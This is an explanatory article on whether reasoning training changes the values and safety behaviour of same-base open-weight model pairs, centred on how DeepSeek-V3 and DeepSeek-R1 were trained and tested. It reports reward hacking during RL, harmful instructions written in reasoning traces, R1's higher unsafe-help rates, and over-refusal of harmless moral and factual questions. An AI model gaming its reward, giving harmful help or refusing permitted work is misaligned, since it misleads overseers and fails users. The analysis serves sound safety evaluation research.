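# Comparing open-weight models that share a base to see whether reasoning training changes their values

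## What two models from one base can reveal

A large language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first and longest stage of training, the model learns only to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Since the end of 2024, several developers have trained one base model in two different ways and released both results as open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. One is a chat model, which answers directly, and the other is a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A same-base pair is two released models that descend from the same base model, or two modes of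 one such model.

The reasoning model gets its abilities largely from reinforcement learning. It attempts problems in mathematics and programming, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. That reward has nothing to do with whether the model should explain how to pick a lock, or whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. But the same weights produce the model's algebra and its moral advice, so rewarding it for correct mathematics and code could also change its values.

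Reasoning training could plausibly make a model safer or less safe. A model that deliberates has more chances to notice that a request is harmful, but Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) report evidence against this common expectation in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) explain why safety might decline. If the reward leaves out safe refusal and fairness, training can raise the scores it does reward while refusal and fairness drift.

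### The stages of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first after the base model. Trainers collect instructions x with good responses y and adjust the weights until the model becomes likely to write such responses itself. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, write the quantity to minimise as

L_SFT = −E[ log π(y | x) ]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after instruction x, and E is the average over the collection. The model learns to copy whatever the examples contain, opinions and refusals included.

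Preference tuning works from comparisons. For each instruction the trainers have a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), looks at how far each response's probability has moved since a reference model π₀, normally the model as SFT left it, and minimises

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ) ]

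Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much weight the ratios get. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

In reasoning RL, the reinforcement learning that gives reasoning models their name, nobody supplies the response. The model writes its own attempts and a program scores them. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the scoring: for mathematics the model puts its final answer in a fixed format so that a program can compare it with the known solution, and for code a compiler runs the submission against test cases. A second, smaller requirement concerns layout. The model must enclose its working in a pair of tags, and the text between them is the reasoning trace. DeepSeek had the model make 16 attempts at each problem and gave each attempt a score relative to the others:

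advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0, the right ones have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The correctness reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't constrain what the trace contains.

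A safety stage is any part of training that rewards or demonstrates harmless answers, even if it isn't a separate step. For example, trainers can include refusals in the SFT examples, or add a second reward for harmlessness to the reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did late in R1's training.

Distillation means training one model on text that another has written. Developers use it because it takes less computing time. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that distilling the small models in that family takes a tenth of the computing time that the full four-stage process would take. A distilled reasoning model may never have gone through reasoning RL, so a comparison that uses one tests the effect of imitating a reasoning model.

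The label "reasoning model" covers several kinds of training, which have different effects. Kini and colleagues compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with chat models that they took as matched baselines, and grouped the reasoning models by training method. Under a neutral prompt, the average toxicity score was about 18% for the baselines, 20% for the distilled models, 31% for the RL models and 42% for those trained on reasoning traces by SFT. The groups contain different models, so the ranking is rough, but pooling them would hide the differences between groups.

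Some models can also answer without a reasoning trace. They write one only when a setting called thinking mode is on, and the weights are the same either way. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that turning thinking mode off in Qwen3 means placing an empty pair of reasoning tags at the start of the model's reply.

### What researchers measure as values

Nobody can open a file of weights and read off what the model values. Researchers measure behaviour, mostly of four kinds.

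Researchers most often measure refusal. They send the model harmful requests, and a judge, usually another language model, labels each response. The unsafe rate is the share of responses that the judge labels as giving harmful help. Latif and colleagues stress that this rate is specific to the judge, set of prompts, mode and sampling setup used. They score the reasoning trace separately from the final answer because a model can write out harmful instructions in the trace and then decline the request in its answer.

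In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, from trolley problems to pandemic triage, and recorded a yes-or-no judgment on each. To measure opinions, Bhatia and colleagues collected 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five free-form answers to each. They had GPT-4o estimate the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and they call the average of these probabilities the model's value on the topic. To study choices under risk, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, offered models pairs of gambles and compared their choices with those of 360 people and of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff.

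All four are indicators of a model's values. Bhatia and colleagues explicitly treat values as latent positions behind the answers, and stances as the visible part. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) likewise starts from the premise that a model's values "resist direct observation", and infers them from 242 questionnaire items.

The indicators agree rather poorly with each other, though they should agree if they all tracked one underlying thing. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire on ten basic human values, such as security and benevolence, then had them choose between courses of action in 3,000 situations drawn from Reddit posts. The priorities a model reported correlated only 0.32 on average with the priorities its choices implied. People did little better, at 0.41. On the situations, every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or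 above, even though the ten models came from ten developers, so this test may have trouble detecting differences between two models that share a base.

*STONIC* (2026) cautions against inferring a model's preferences from benchmarks in which it matches texts to values, because a model can recognise a value without preferring it. Even direct moral verdicts can change with the order of the options. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one man to his death would save several others. When the two options were reversed, the share of "no" answers rose to 66%, and the share of non-answers fell from 55% to 28%. This shift is unlikely to reflect a change in o3's ethics.

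### Disposition, competence and manner of answering

Here, a value change is a lasting shift, stored in the weights, in what a model tends to refuse, endorse or choose. Reasoning training can also produce the same change in a model's score in two other ways.

Reasoning training can improve a model's competence in ways that look like a change in values. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, distinguish capabilities, of which more is always better for the task, from propensities such as risk aversion, where too much and too little are both harmful. They warn that many tests mix the two. In one of their examples, a model must choose between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The expected payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A model that is bad at multiplying might choose the first or third option,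 but after some mathematics training it chooses the second. An observer would record a new attitude to risk even though only the model's arithmetic had changed. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much like a payoff-maximising agent while conversational models do not, and they identify mathematical training as the likely cause. A gain in skill explains that result at least as well as a change in preferences does.

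Romero-Alvarado and colleagues avoid this difficulty by asking questions too easy for ability to be the obstacle. If a model chooses a red pot with $100 over a blue pot with $200, it is presumably not because it can't tell which amount is larger.

Competence can also distort measures of refusal. Latif and colleagues tested models on encoded harmful requests and point out that a low rate of harmful help is weak evidence of refusal, because a model that cannot decode a request will also fail to fulfil it. Better reasoning could therefore make a model look less safe with no change in its willingness to help. Still, *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of what models do with dangerous tools under pressure, found general capability largely unrelated to safe behaviour.

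The other way a score can change is that the model answers differently. Kini and colleagues had models judge short everyday actions as wrong or not wrong. The chat baselines were right 59% of the time, while the models that had learned reasoning by SFT were right only 26% of the time. But refusals on the same harmless questions rose from 0.5% to 83%. The 26% and the 83% add up to more than 100%, so they can't be exclusive shares of the same answers, and the accuracy figure deserves some suspicion. Because these models had mostly stopped giving verdicts, we can't tell from the score whether they would have judged worse.

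Missing answers cause a similar problem. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model in Latif and colleagues' audit, produced a recordable final answer to only 64% of the prompts in one benchmark, and 18% of those answers were unsafe. If the researchers had counted every missing answer as safe, the unsafe rate would have dropped to 12%, and the model would have looked safer because it failed to finish some responses.

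Madur's results show the milder form. Turning on thinking, with the weights fixed, flipped the yes-or-no verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model. It changed the label the model gave its own reasoning, such as "utilitarian" or "deontological", in 9% to 19%. In all five models, the label changed more often than the verdict.

### A natural experiment, up to a point

The best way to learn what reasoning RL does would be to train a model twice, with and without it, keeping everything else the same. Few outside the large developers can afford that at full scale. A published pair of models from the same base is the next best option, and resembles what epidemiologists call a natural experiment. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines one as an event or process outside the researcher's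 control that divides a population into groups with different exposure to some treatment. The comparison is informative if the groups are otherwise similar, and ideally they differ in nothing else that affects the outcome.

de Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health*, retell the classic case. In nineteenth-century London two companies supplied water to the same districts. One, the Lambeth, had moved its intake pipe upstream on the Thames; the other, the Southwark and Vauxhall, had not. Which company served a given house was close to a matter of chance. Households on Lambeth water had far fewer cholera deaths, and the physician John Snow could conclude that water carried the disease. The argument depends on that element of chance. Some methodologists reserve the term "natural experiment" for cases where assignment is as good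 as random, while Craig and colleagues prefer a wider definition and treat near-randomness as one end of a spectrum.

Two models from one base are more closely matched than the houses John Snow compared in his cholera study, because they start out identical. They share their pretraining data, architecture (the layout of the network) and starting weights. If they later answer questions about abortion differently, their pretraining data cannot be the reason.

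In other respects, a pair of models from one base makes a weaker comparison than Snow's. Sharing a base does not control for anything that happens afterwards, including the SFT examples, the preference comparisons, the problems and rewards in reinforcement learning, the size and placement of any safety stage, and the length of each stage. Developers choose all of these to suit the product, and they rarely change just one. In Olmo 3, which has a chat branch and a reasoning branch from one base, the reasoning branch had the higher unsafe rate. Latif and colleagues point out that this gap does not show that reasoning was the cause, because the branches also differ in training data and objectives. Snow also had whole districts of houses on each side, whereas a pair has only one model on each, so the chance effects of a single training run do not average out.

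### Splitting the difference in two

Part of the tangle comes apart with a little bookkeeping. Let Y(w, m) be some measured behaviour, say the unsafe rate, for weights w and mode m. The weights are those of the chat model (C) or the reasoning model (R). The mode is direct (D) or thinking (T). A headline comparison sets the reasoning model with its trace against the chat model without one, and that difference splits exactly:

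Y(R,T) − Y(C,D) = [Y(R,T) − Y(R,D)] + [Y(R,D) − Y(C,D)]

The first bracket is the mode effect, the part of the difference that comes from writing a reasoning trace while the weights stay fixed. The second is the weight effect, the part that comes from different weights while both models answer directly. The table gives invented unsafe rates for a hypothetical pair of models.

| | Direct (D) | Thinking (T) |
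|---|---|---|
| Chat weights (C) | 10% | 12% |
| Reasoning weights (R) | 13% | 18% |

The total difference is 18 − 10 = 8 percentage points, of which the mode effect is 18 − 13 = 5 and the weight effect is 13 − 10 = 3. Reporting only the 8 points as the effect of reasoning training on the model's values would include 5 points that disappear when a user switches modes.

The formula leaves out the fourth cell, the chat weights made to think. Using that cell instead of Y(R,D) gives a weight effect of 18 − 12 = 6 and a mode effect of 12 − 10 = 2. The total is still 8, but the split depends on a convention about whether to change the weights or the mode first. The order matters because, in this example, writing a trace has a larger effect with the reasoning weights than with the chat weights. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) uses the same four cells to study accuracy after further training. Only two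 of them are observable in that setting, and the study estimates the others by directly changing how much the model engages in thinking while keeping its weights fixed. For many released pairs, even Y(R,D) is missing because the reasoning model has no direct mode, and then the 8 points cannot be divided.

The distinction has already overturned at least one interpretation of data. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) examined whether reasoning erodes a conversational quality it calls "warm restraint". Comparisons between separately trained chat and reasoning models had shown large losses, of 1.9 to 2.7 points on its scale. In 11 models whose thinking can be switched on or off, turning it on produced no significant loss in any of them, and the pooled effect was +0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. The mode effect was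 therefore about nil, and the losses had to come from other differences between the separately trained models.

The switch is an imperfect control because a model with thinking off may still draw on what it learned with thinking on. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) avoids using such models as students in its experiments, since a student might bypass the switch and make its gains hard to interpret. The amount of thinking also varies when the switch is on. At the lightest settings available, the average trace in Madur's study ran from 33 tokens (word fragments) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for a Qwen3.5 model, and one of Google's models still did a little thinking at its lowest setting.

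For judging deployment, a mode effect amounts to a value change if people only ever use the model with thinking on, because the 18% is what they get. But a difference that appears or disappears when thinking is switched on or off, while the weights stay the same, is poor evidence of what training changed in those weights.

The weight effect is the better evidence, but it doesn't isolate reinforcement learning because it includes the effects of every difference in how the two models were trained. In the invented example, the 3 points could be the sum of +5, because the reasoning model saw fewer demonstrations of refusal in SFT, and −2, because reasoning RL made it slightly safer. Attributing the 3 points to RL would then get the sign of its effect wrong. An SFT difference of that size is plausible. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama 3 base model on two sets of examples, with no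 reasoning RL, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points with one set and by 1 with the other.

To estimate the RL term, a researcher needs the reasoning model's checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, tested in the same mode as the finished model. Most developers do not release that checkpoint. When it is available, subtracting its score from the finished model's removes the effect of earlier SFT and preference tuning. But if the RL stage also rewarded harmlessness, as DeepSeek-R1's did, the difference still combines the effects of that reward and the reward for correct answers.

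## How DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were trained, December 2024 to January 2025

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Both were trained from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that training the base model took 14.8 trillion tokens of text and about 2.78 million GPU hours, and that turning it into V3 took another 5,000 GPU hours. Turning the base model into R1 took 41,000 GPU hours, plus 5,000 to prepare the supervised fine-tuning examples, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The differences between the two models therefore come from a small final part of training, but that part had many steps, and DeepSeek changed nearly all of them between V3 and R1.

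DeepSeek trained both R1 and the chat model V3 from V3-Base. The similar names make this easy to get wrong. Sebastian Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, for instance, calls V3 itself the base model and describes R1 as V3 with additional training. V3's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could affect R1 only through text that V3 wrote or judged, though R1's training used a good deal of such text.

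### V3, a chat model with some reasoning training

DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on about 1.5 million examples, going through the set twice. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, DeepSeek-V2.5, an older chat model, wrote the responses and human annotators checked them. The examples in mathematics, programming and logic derive from an internal R1 model. This must have been an earlier version than the R1 released in January, because the released R1 learned partly from V3.

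The internal R1 model's solutions were accurate but long, badly formatted and prone to what DeepSeek calls overthinking, so DeepSeek did not copy them straight into V3's training set. Instead, it built a separate expert model for each domain and trained it on two versions of each problem, one with an ordinary solution and one with R1's solution and a standing instruction to reflect and verify. After some hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, the expert had learned to check its work as R1 did, even without the instruction. DeepSeek then used the experts to generate many solutions and selected the good ones as training examples for V3.

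V3 was fine-tuned partly on data generated by an internal version of R1, so it already has some of R1's way of working. When DeepSeek tried the same kind of data on the older V2.5, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and the average response grew from 769 to 1,510 tokens.

V3 also went through reinforcement learning (RL). For problems with a checkable answer, rules or a compiler supplied the reward, as they later did for R1. For the rest, DeepSeek used a reward model, a network trained from V3's SFT checkpoint to score responses. The prompts covered programming, mathematics, writing, role-play and question answering. DeepSeek doesn't report the number of RL steps, but all of V3's post-training fits into those 5,000 GPU hours. Comparing V3 with R1 therefore means comparing a model that had a little reasoning RL with one that had a lot.

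### R1-Zero and GRPO

Before R1, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, without SFT. DeepSeek put each problem into a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant first thinks and then answers. The problems for this kind of training were 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 software bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions (nearly half of them chemistry) and 15,000 logic puzzles. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and DeepSeek added an equally weighted reward for layout. It avoided learned reward models at this stage because of reward hacking, in which a model finds responses that score well without being good.

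Each of these problems has a right answer, and none requires a moral judgment or a refusal. Refusing to answer would earn a 0, the same as a wrong answer, so if the training teaches the model anything about refusing, it teaches the model not to refuse.

The algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek also used for V3. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt will go. GRPO does without this network by comparing the 16 attempts at a problem with each other. The advantage A_i of attempt i is how far its reward lies above or below the group mean, in standard deviations. When the reward is simply 1 or 0, the advantage depends only on p, the share of attempts that succeeded:

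A(right) = √((1 − p) / p)  and  A(wrong) = −√(p / (1 − p))

If one of 16 attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +3.9, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. If 15 succeed and one fails, the failure gets about −3.9 and each success about +0.26. Rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones therefore have the strongest effect on training. When all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, there is no difference between them to learn from.

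GRPO then adjusts the weights to increase the average, over questions and attempts, of

min( ρ_i A_i , clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_i

Here ρ_i is the probability of attempt i under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The two probabilities diverge because DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and then made 16 successive updates from them. The clip function limits ρ_i to a range whose width is set by ε, so once an attempt has gained or lost enough probability, moving it further in the same direction during that round does not increase the formula's value. The last term, β D_i, penalizes moving away from a reference model.

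Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions, and the model made 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. During training, the share of problems it solved in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. V3 solves 39.2%.

### Why the penalty did not hold the model near its base

A reader who sees the penalty in the formula might conclude that R1-Zero had to stay close to V3-Base, values included. The penalty has the form

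D_i = π_ref / π − log(π_ref / π) − 1

where π is the attempt's probability under the current model and π_ref its probability under the reference. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part.

DeepSeek set the coefficient β to 0.001, which makes the penalty weak. When an attempt is twice as likely as it is under the reference model, D is about 0.19 and the penalty is about 0.0002, while advantages are typically around 1.

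More importantly, DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps with the latest version of the model in training. V3-Base was the reference for only the first 400 of the 10,400 steps, and after that the penalty no longer depended on distance from V3-Base. The penalty limited how fast the model could move within each of the 26 stretches, but it didn't limit the total movement. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift, so 26 equal small shifts in one direction would produce a divergence from V3-Base about 676 times that of a single stretch. DeepSeek did this deliberately, because a model learning to write long traces can move far from where it began over thousands of steps, and the company wanted to leave it room to explore while keeping each stretch of training stable.

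Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published checkpoints from before and after training and counted the parameters that had stayed the same to within 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left 86% of parameters unchanged between V3-Base and R1-Zero. In smaller models where they could examine SFT separately, SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They found that KL penalties did little to explain the difference. They conjecture that it arises because in reinforcement learning a model mostly trains on text close to what it would write anyway.

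Changing the remaining 14% of R1-Zero's parameters, about 94 billion, was enough to multiply its AIME score by five, so the 86% figure doesn't show that 86% of its values are intact. V3 and R1 both went through SFT. If the pattern from the smaller models holds for them, SFT altered many more of their weights than reinforcement learning did, and it should be considered at least as seriously as a possible cause when their answers differ.

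### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was unpleasant to read. Its reasoning traces mixed languages, and its final answers often gave only the result, without explanation. DeepSeek designed R1 to fix these problems, training it by alternating between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

To train R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on several thousand long reasoning traces, a step it calls a cold start, so that reinforcement learning would not start from the base model. The first round of reinforcement learning then worked much as it had for R1-Zero, with an added reward for the proportion of words in the trace that were in the target language. This reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the traces more readable.

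DeepSeek then used the resulting checkpoint to generate several solutions to each of a large set of problems. It kept only the correct solutions, and also discarded those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For problems where no rule could be used to check the answer, DeepSeek had V3 compare it with a reference solution. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, factual questions and translation.

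DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined set instead of continuing to train the checkpoint that had written the examples, so R1 was not built on the weights from the first round of reinforcement learning. Any change that round made to the model's values could reach R1 only if it showed in the text of the examples, which were mostly solutions to math and programming problems that had passed a correctness test. At this point, R1 was a model distilled from an earlier version of itself.

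The make-up of this second set also matters for values, because refusals and opinions would appear mainly in its general part. That part has 177,812 of the 804,745 examples, or 22%, but only about 6% of the text, because general examples average 1,420 tokens and mathematical ones 6,094. DeepSeek also started this fine-tuning with a learning rate ten times the one it had used for V3. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights.

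The last stage was a second round of reinforcement learning, with 1,700 steps. The first 1,300 steps rewarded correct reasoning and consistent language. DeepSeek added general prompts and rewards from two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, only in the last 400 steps. It kept this part short because of reward hacking. In a trial with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the trained model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse.

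Reinforcement learning acted directly on R1's final weights for 1,700 steps, about a sixth as many as for R1-Zero. Nearly a quarter of R1's steps included rewards for being helpful or harmless.

### The origin of R1's first-person voice

R1's traces read like someone thinking aloud because DeepSeek chose that style for the cold-start examples. It sampled traces from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had human annotators rewrite some in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also had V3 polish the reasoning, translate it into the language of the question and write a clear summary.

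DeepSeek asked for reasoning traces in the first person because, it said, users find them more intuitive and engaging. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid personal pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek acknowledges that the first-person style may lead users to trust the model too much, and states that the vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

The larger SFT set followed the same design. When V3 wrote traces for everyday requests, DeepSeek wanted short paragraphs, a conversational tone, and an opening that considered who the user was and any needs the user might not have stated. In one published example, the trace for a comic poem request begins "Okay, I need to help the user". A researcher who scored such traces for benevolence would probably rate R1 highly, but the score would at least partly reflect DeepSeek's style guide.

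Reinforcement learning also changed R1-Zero's style. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent over its training, though it had no SFT examples to learn them from. SFT and reinforcement learning therefore affect style differently, and comparing R1 with R1-Zero is a rough way to separate their effects. A trait that R1 has and R1-Zero lacks, such as the habit of writing "I", is poor evidence of what rewarding correct answers does.

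### What safety training each model had

R1's safety stage is fairly well documented. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses, and included 12,000 questions about harmlessness and 66,000 about helpfulness in the last stage of reinforcement learning. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer, but the safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning trace, so training also rewarded R1 for keeping harmful material out of its reasoning.

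The stage was short, however. If DeepSeek kept to 32 questions per step, the last 400 steps could include at most 12,800 questions, including mathematics, so most of the 78,000 general questions would never have been used.

On Chinese SimpleQA, a test of brief factual questions, V3 answers 68.0% correctly and R1 63.7%. DeepSeek attributes the drop to R1's tendency to refuse certain questions after its short safety stage, and reports that without that stage R1 could have scored above 70%, higher than V3. The two published scores alone might therefore be misread as evidence that reasoning training reduces factual knowledge.

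Much less is known about V3's safety training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes no safety dataset or safety reward model for post-training. The closest thing it describes is constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges responses against written principles. DeepSeek followed this method for open-ended questions, using V3's own votes on responses as feedback. DeepSeek does not publish the principles, so outsiders cannot tell how many concerned harm.

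V3 may have had some safety training, since it does well on several standard safety tests and must have learned to do so at some point. DeepSeek also writes that R1's preference stage built on V3's pipeline, with a similar mix of prompts and preference pairs. Perhaps V3 had a comparable stage that the company didn't think worth describing. A difference in safety scores between V3 and R1 is therefore hard to interpret, because we know roughly how much safety training R1 had but not how much V3 had.

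### How each model helped to train the other

In a good natural experiment the treatment doesn't leak from one group to the other. Here it leaked in both directions. V3 learned its mathematics, programming and logic from examples that go back to an R1 model. R1 in turn learned from V3 at almost every stage:

- V3 polished the cold-start traces.
- V3 decided whether some of the 600,000 reasoning examples were correct.
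- R1's non-reasoning examples reused portions of V3's SFT set, and V3 wrote reasoning traces for some of them.
- V3 judged the pairs of responses that trained R1's helpfulness reward model.

To judge pairs of responses, DeepSeek prompted V3 to write its own answer to the user's prompt first, then compare both candidates with that answer and choose the better one. This favored responses that resembled what V3 would have written. DeepSeek trained the reward model on these choices and then used it to train R1, so R1's training partly rewarded the kinds of answers V3 preferred.

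Most of this exchange should make the two models more alike. If V3 and R1 answer a question about immigration in the same way, it may be because both learned from the same examples, many of them written by V2.5. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that reasoning RL leaves values unchanged. Finding a difference despite so much shared training data is more informative, although it could come from anything the models did not share.

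R1 influenced V3 through technical problems, while V3 influenced R1 largely through everyday requests, which are much closer to the questions in value tests. Researchers have since run experiments on whether values can pass from one model to another through text that is not about values. If values can't pass this way, V3's influence on R1 is the main concern.

### R1-Zero as the cleaner comparison

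R1-Zero avoids most of these problems. It was trained from V3-Base using only reinforcement learning, with rewards only for correctness and format. It had no SFT, preference rewards or safety stage, and it was not trained on V3's outputs. DeepSeek has released the weights of both models, and comparing them is by far the best way within the DeepSeek family to isolate the effect of reasoning RL.

V3-Base is the right model to compare with R1-Zero. A comparison with V3 would again be confounded, because any difference could come from R1-Zero's long reinforcement learning or from V3's training on 1.5 million examples.

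One difficulty in testing R1-Zero's values is that it follows instructions poorly. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a response obeys checkable instructions such as a length limit, it satisfies 46.6% of prompts, compared with 86.1% for V3 and 83.3% for R1. Even V3-Base scores 58.6%, so this skill declined during reinforcement learning. Many value tests ask for a number from a scale or a one-word verdict, and a model that fails to follow about half its instructions will leave many of those answers blank or unreadable. R1-Zero also mixes languages, which makes its responses harder for judges to score.

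V3-Base had no safety training, so it had no trained refusals to lose. Comparing it with R1-Zero can show whether reinforcement learning shifts the leanings a model picked up in pretraining, but even a better test of these two models couldn't show whether reinforcement learning weakens refusals that a developer trained in. The effect on refusals is the more pressing concern for people who deploy these models.

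DeepSeek had three intermediate checkpoints of R1 that would help, called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Dev1 is the model after the cold start, Dev2 after the first round of reinforcement learning, and Dev3 after the second round of SFT. Dev1 and Dev2 would make an excellent pair to compare, since both had learned to follow instructions and only reinforcement learning without a safety reward separates them. DeepSeek published a table of results by stage, which shows, for example, that the share of hard programming problems solved rose from 23.2% to 30.4% between the two, but the table has no column for safety. DeepSeek's list of released weights has R1, R1-Zero and six smaller distilled models, but none of the Dev checkpoints.

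The distilled models are small enough to run cheaply, but they were trained differently from R1. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Those examples date from before R1's last stage, so R1's safety rewards cannot have influenced them. The largest of the six started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was already a finished chat model. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning alone for over 10,000 steps. Comparing that model with the distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B would have allowed a direct comparison of the two methods, but it isn't on the list of released weights either.

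The original V3 and R1, released in December 2024 and January 2025, remain the best-documented pair in the family. DeepSeek published no specific account of how it trained R1-0528, the May 2025 update, and with V3.1 it merged chat and reasoning into one model, as Raschka recounts. R1 has no setting for answering directly, so a difference between it and V3 mixes the mode effect with the weight effect. The table lists the documented differences in how DeepSeek made the two models and notes what its account of V3 does not cover.

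| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | About 1.5 million | Several thousand for the cold start; then, from V3-Base again, about 800,000 |
| Passes through the SFT set | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Learning rate in SFT | 0.000005, falling to 0.000001 | 0.00005, falling to 0.000005 |
| Source of reasoning examples | Expert models trained on an internal R1's solutions | R1's own checkpoint after its first round of reinforcement learning |
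| Source of other examples | V2.5, checked by people | Partly V3's SFT set, with some traces written by V3 |
| Form of response | Direct answer | Long trace, then a summary |
| Designed voice | None described | First person, conversational, attentive to the user's unstated needs |
| Rounds of reinforcement learning | One described, length not given | Two, the second of 1,700 steps |
| Rewards for correct answers | Mathematics, code and other checkable questions | Mathematics, code, science and logic |
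| Reward for consistent language | None described | Yes |
| Preference rewards | Reward model made from V3's SFT checkpoint; V3's own votes | Helpfulness model trained on pairs V3 judged; last 400 steps only |
| Safety stage | None described; unpublished principles may have covered harm | Reward model trained on 106,000 prompts; 12,000 harmlessness questions; last 400 steps only |
| GPU hours after the base model | 5,000 | 41,000, plus 5,000 to create SFT data |

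## What separated DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek-V3 in tests, 2025

Most 2025 comparisons of V3 and R1 tested how the two models handle harmful requests, though some used gambles and games. R1 often handled harmful requests worse than V3, by an amount that depended on the requests and on whether the judge read R1's reasoning trace. In a few tests, R1 did better.

### DeepSeek's own comparison

DeepSeek published its safety results, with and without an external filter, in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*. On the company's own service, this filter checks conversations against a list of keywords and sends suspicious ones to V3 with a prompt that sets out 11 safety standards. The service may withdraw the response based on V3's output. The unfiltered results are better for comparing the two models, because people who download the weights don't get the filter and R1's filtered scores partly measure how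 well V3 screens conversations.

For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o classified each response as unsafe if it broke ethical or safety standards, safe if it dealt with the question and warned of the risks, or a rejection if it declined to answer. In a sample that DeepSeek checked, GPT-4o and human reviewers agreed more than 95% of the time.

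V3's unsafe rate was 17.6% and R1's was 25.2%. DeepSeek reports only percentages for its four broad categories, but they are precise enough to calculate the underlying numbers of questions and responses.

| Category | Questions | V3 unsafe | R1 unsafe | Extra unsafe responses from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 320 | 20.3% | 19.7% | −2 |
| Illegal acts | 440 | 17.3% | 28.9% | 51 |
| Harmful behavior | 200 | 17.5% | 32.5% | 30 |
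| Ethics | 160 | 13.1% | 16.9% | 6 |
| All | 1,120 | 17.6% | 25.2% | 85 |

The overall gap is about three times its standard error, even if the Chinese and English versions of a question count as one, so it probably isn't due to chance in which questions were chosen. Nearly all of the gap comes from questions about illegal acts, such as drug dealing and cybercrime, and harmful behavior, which includes self-harm, threats and invasions of privacy. There is no gap on discrimination.

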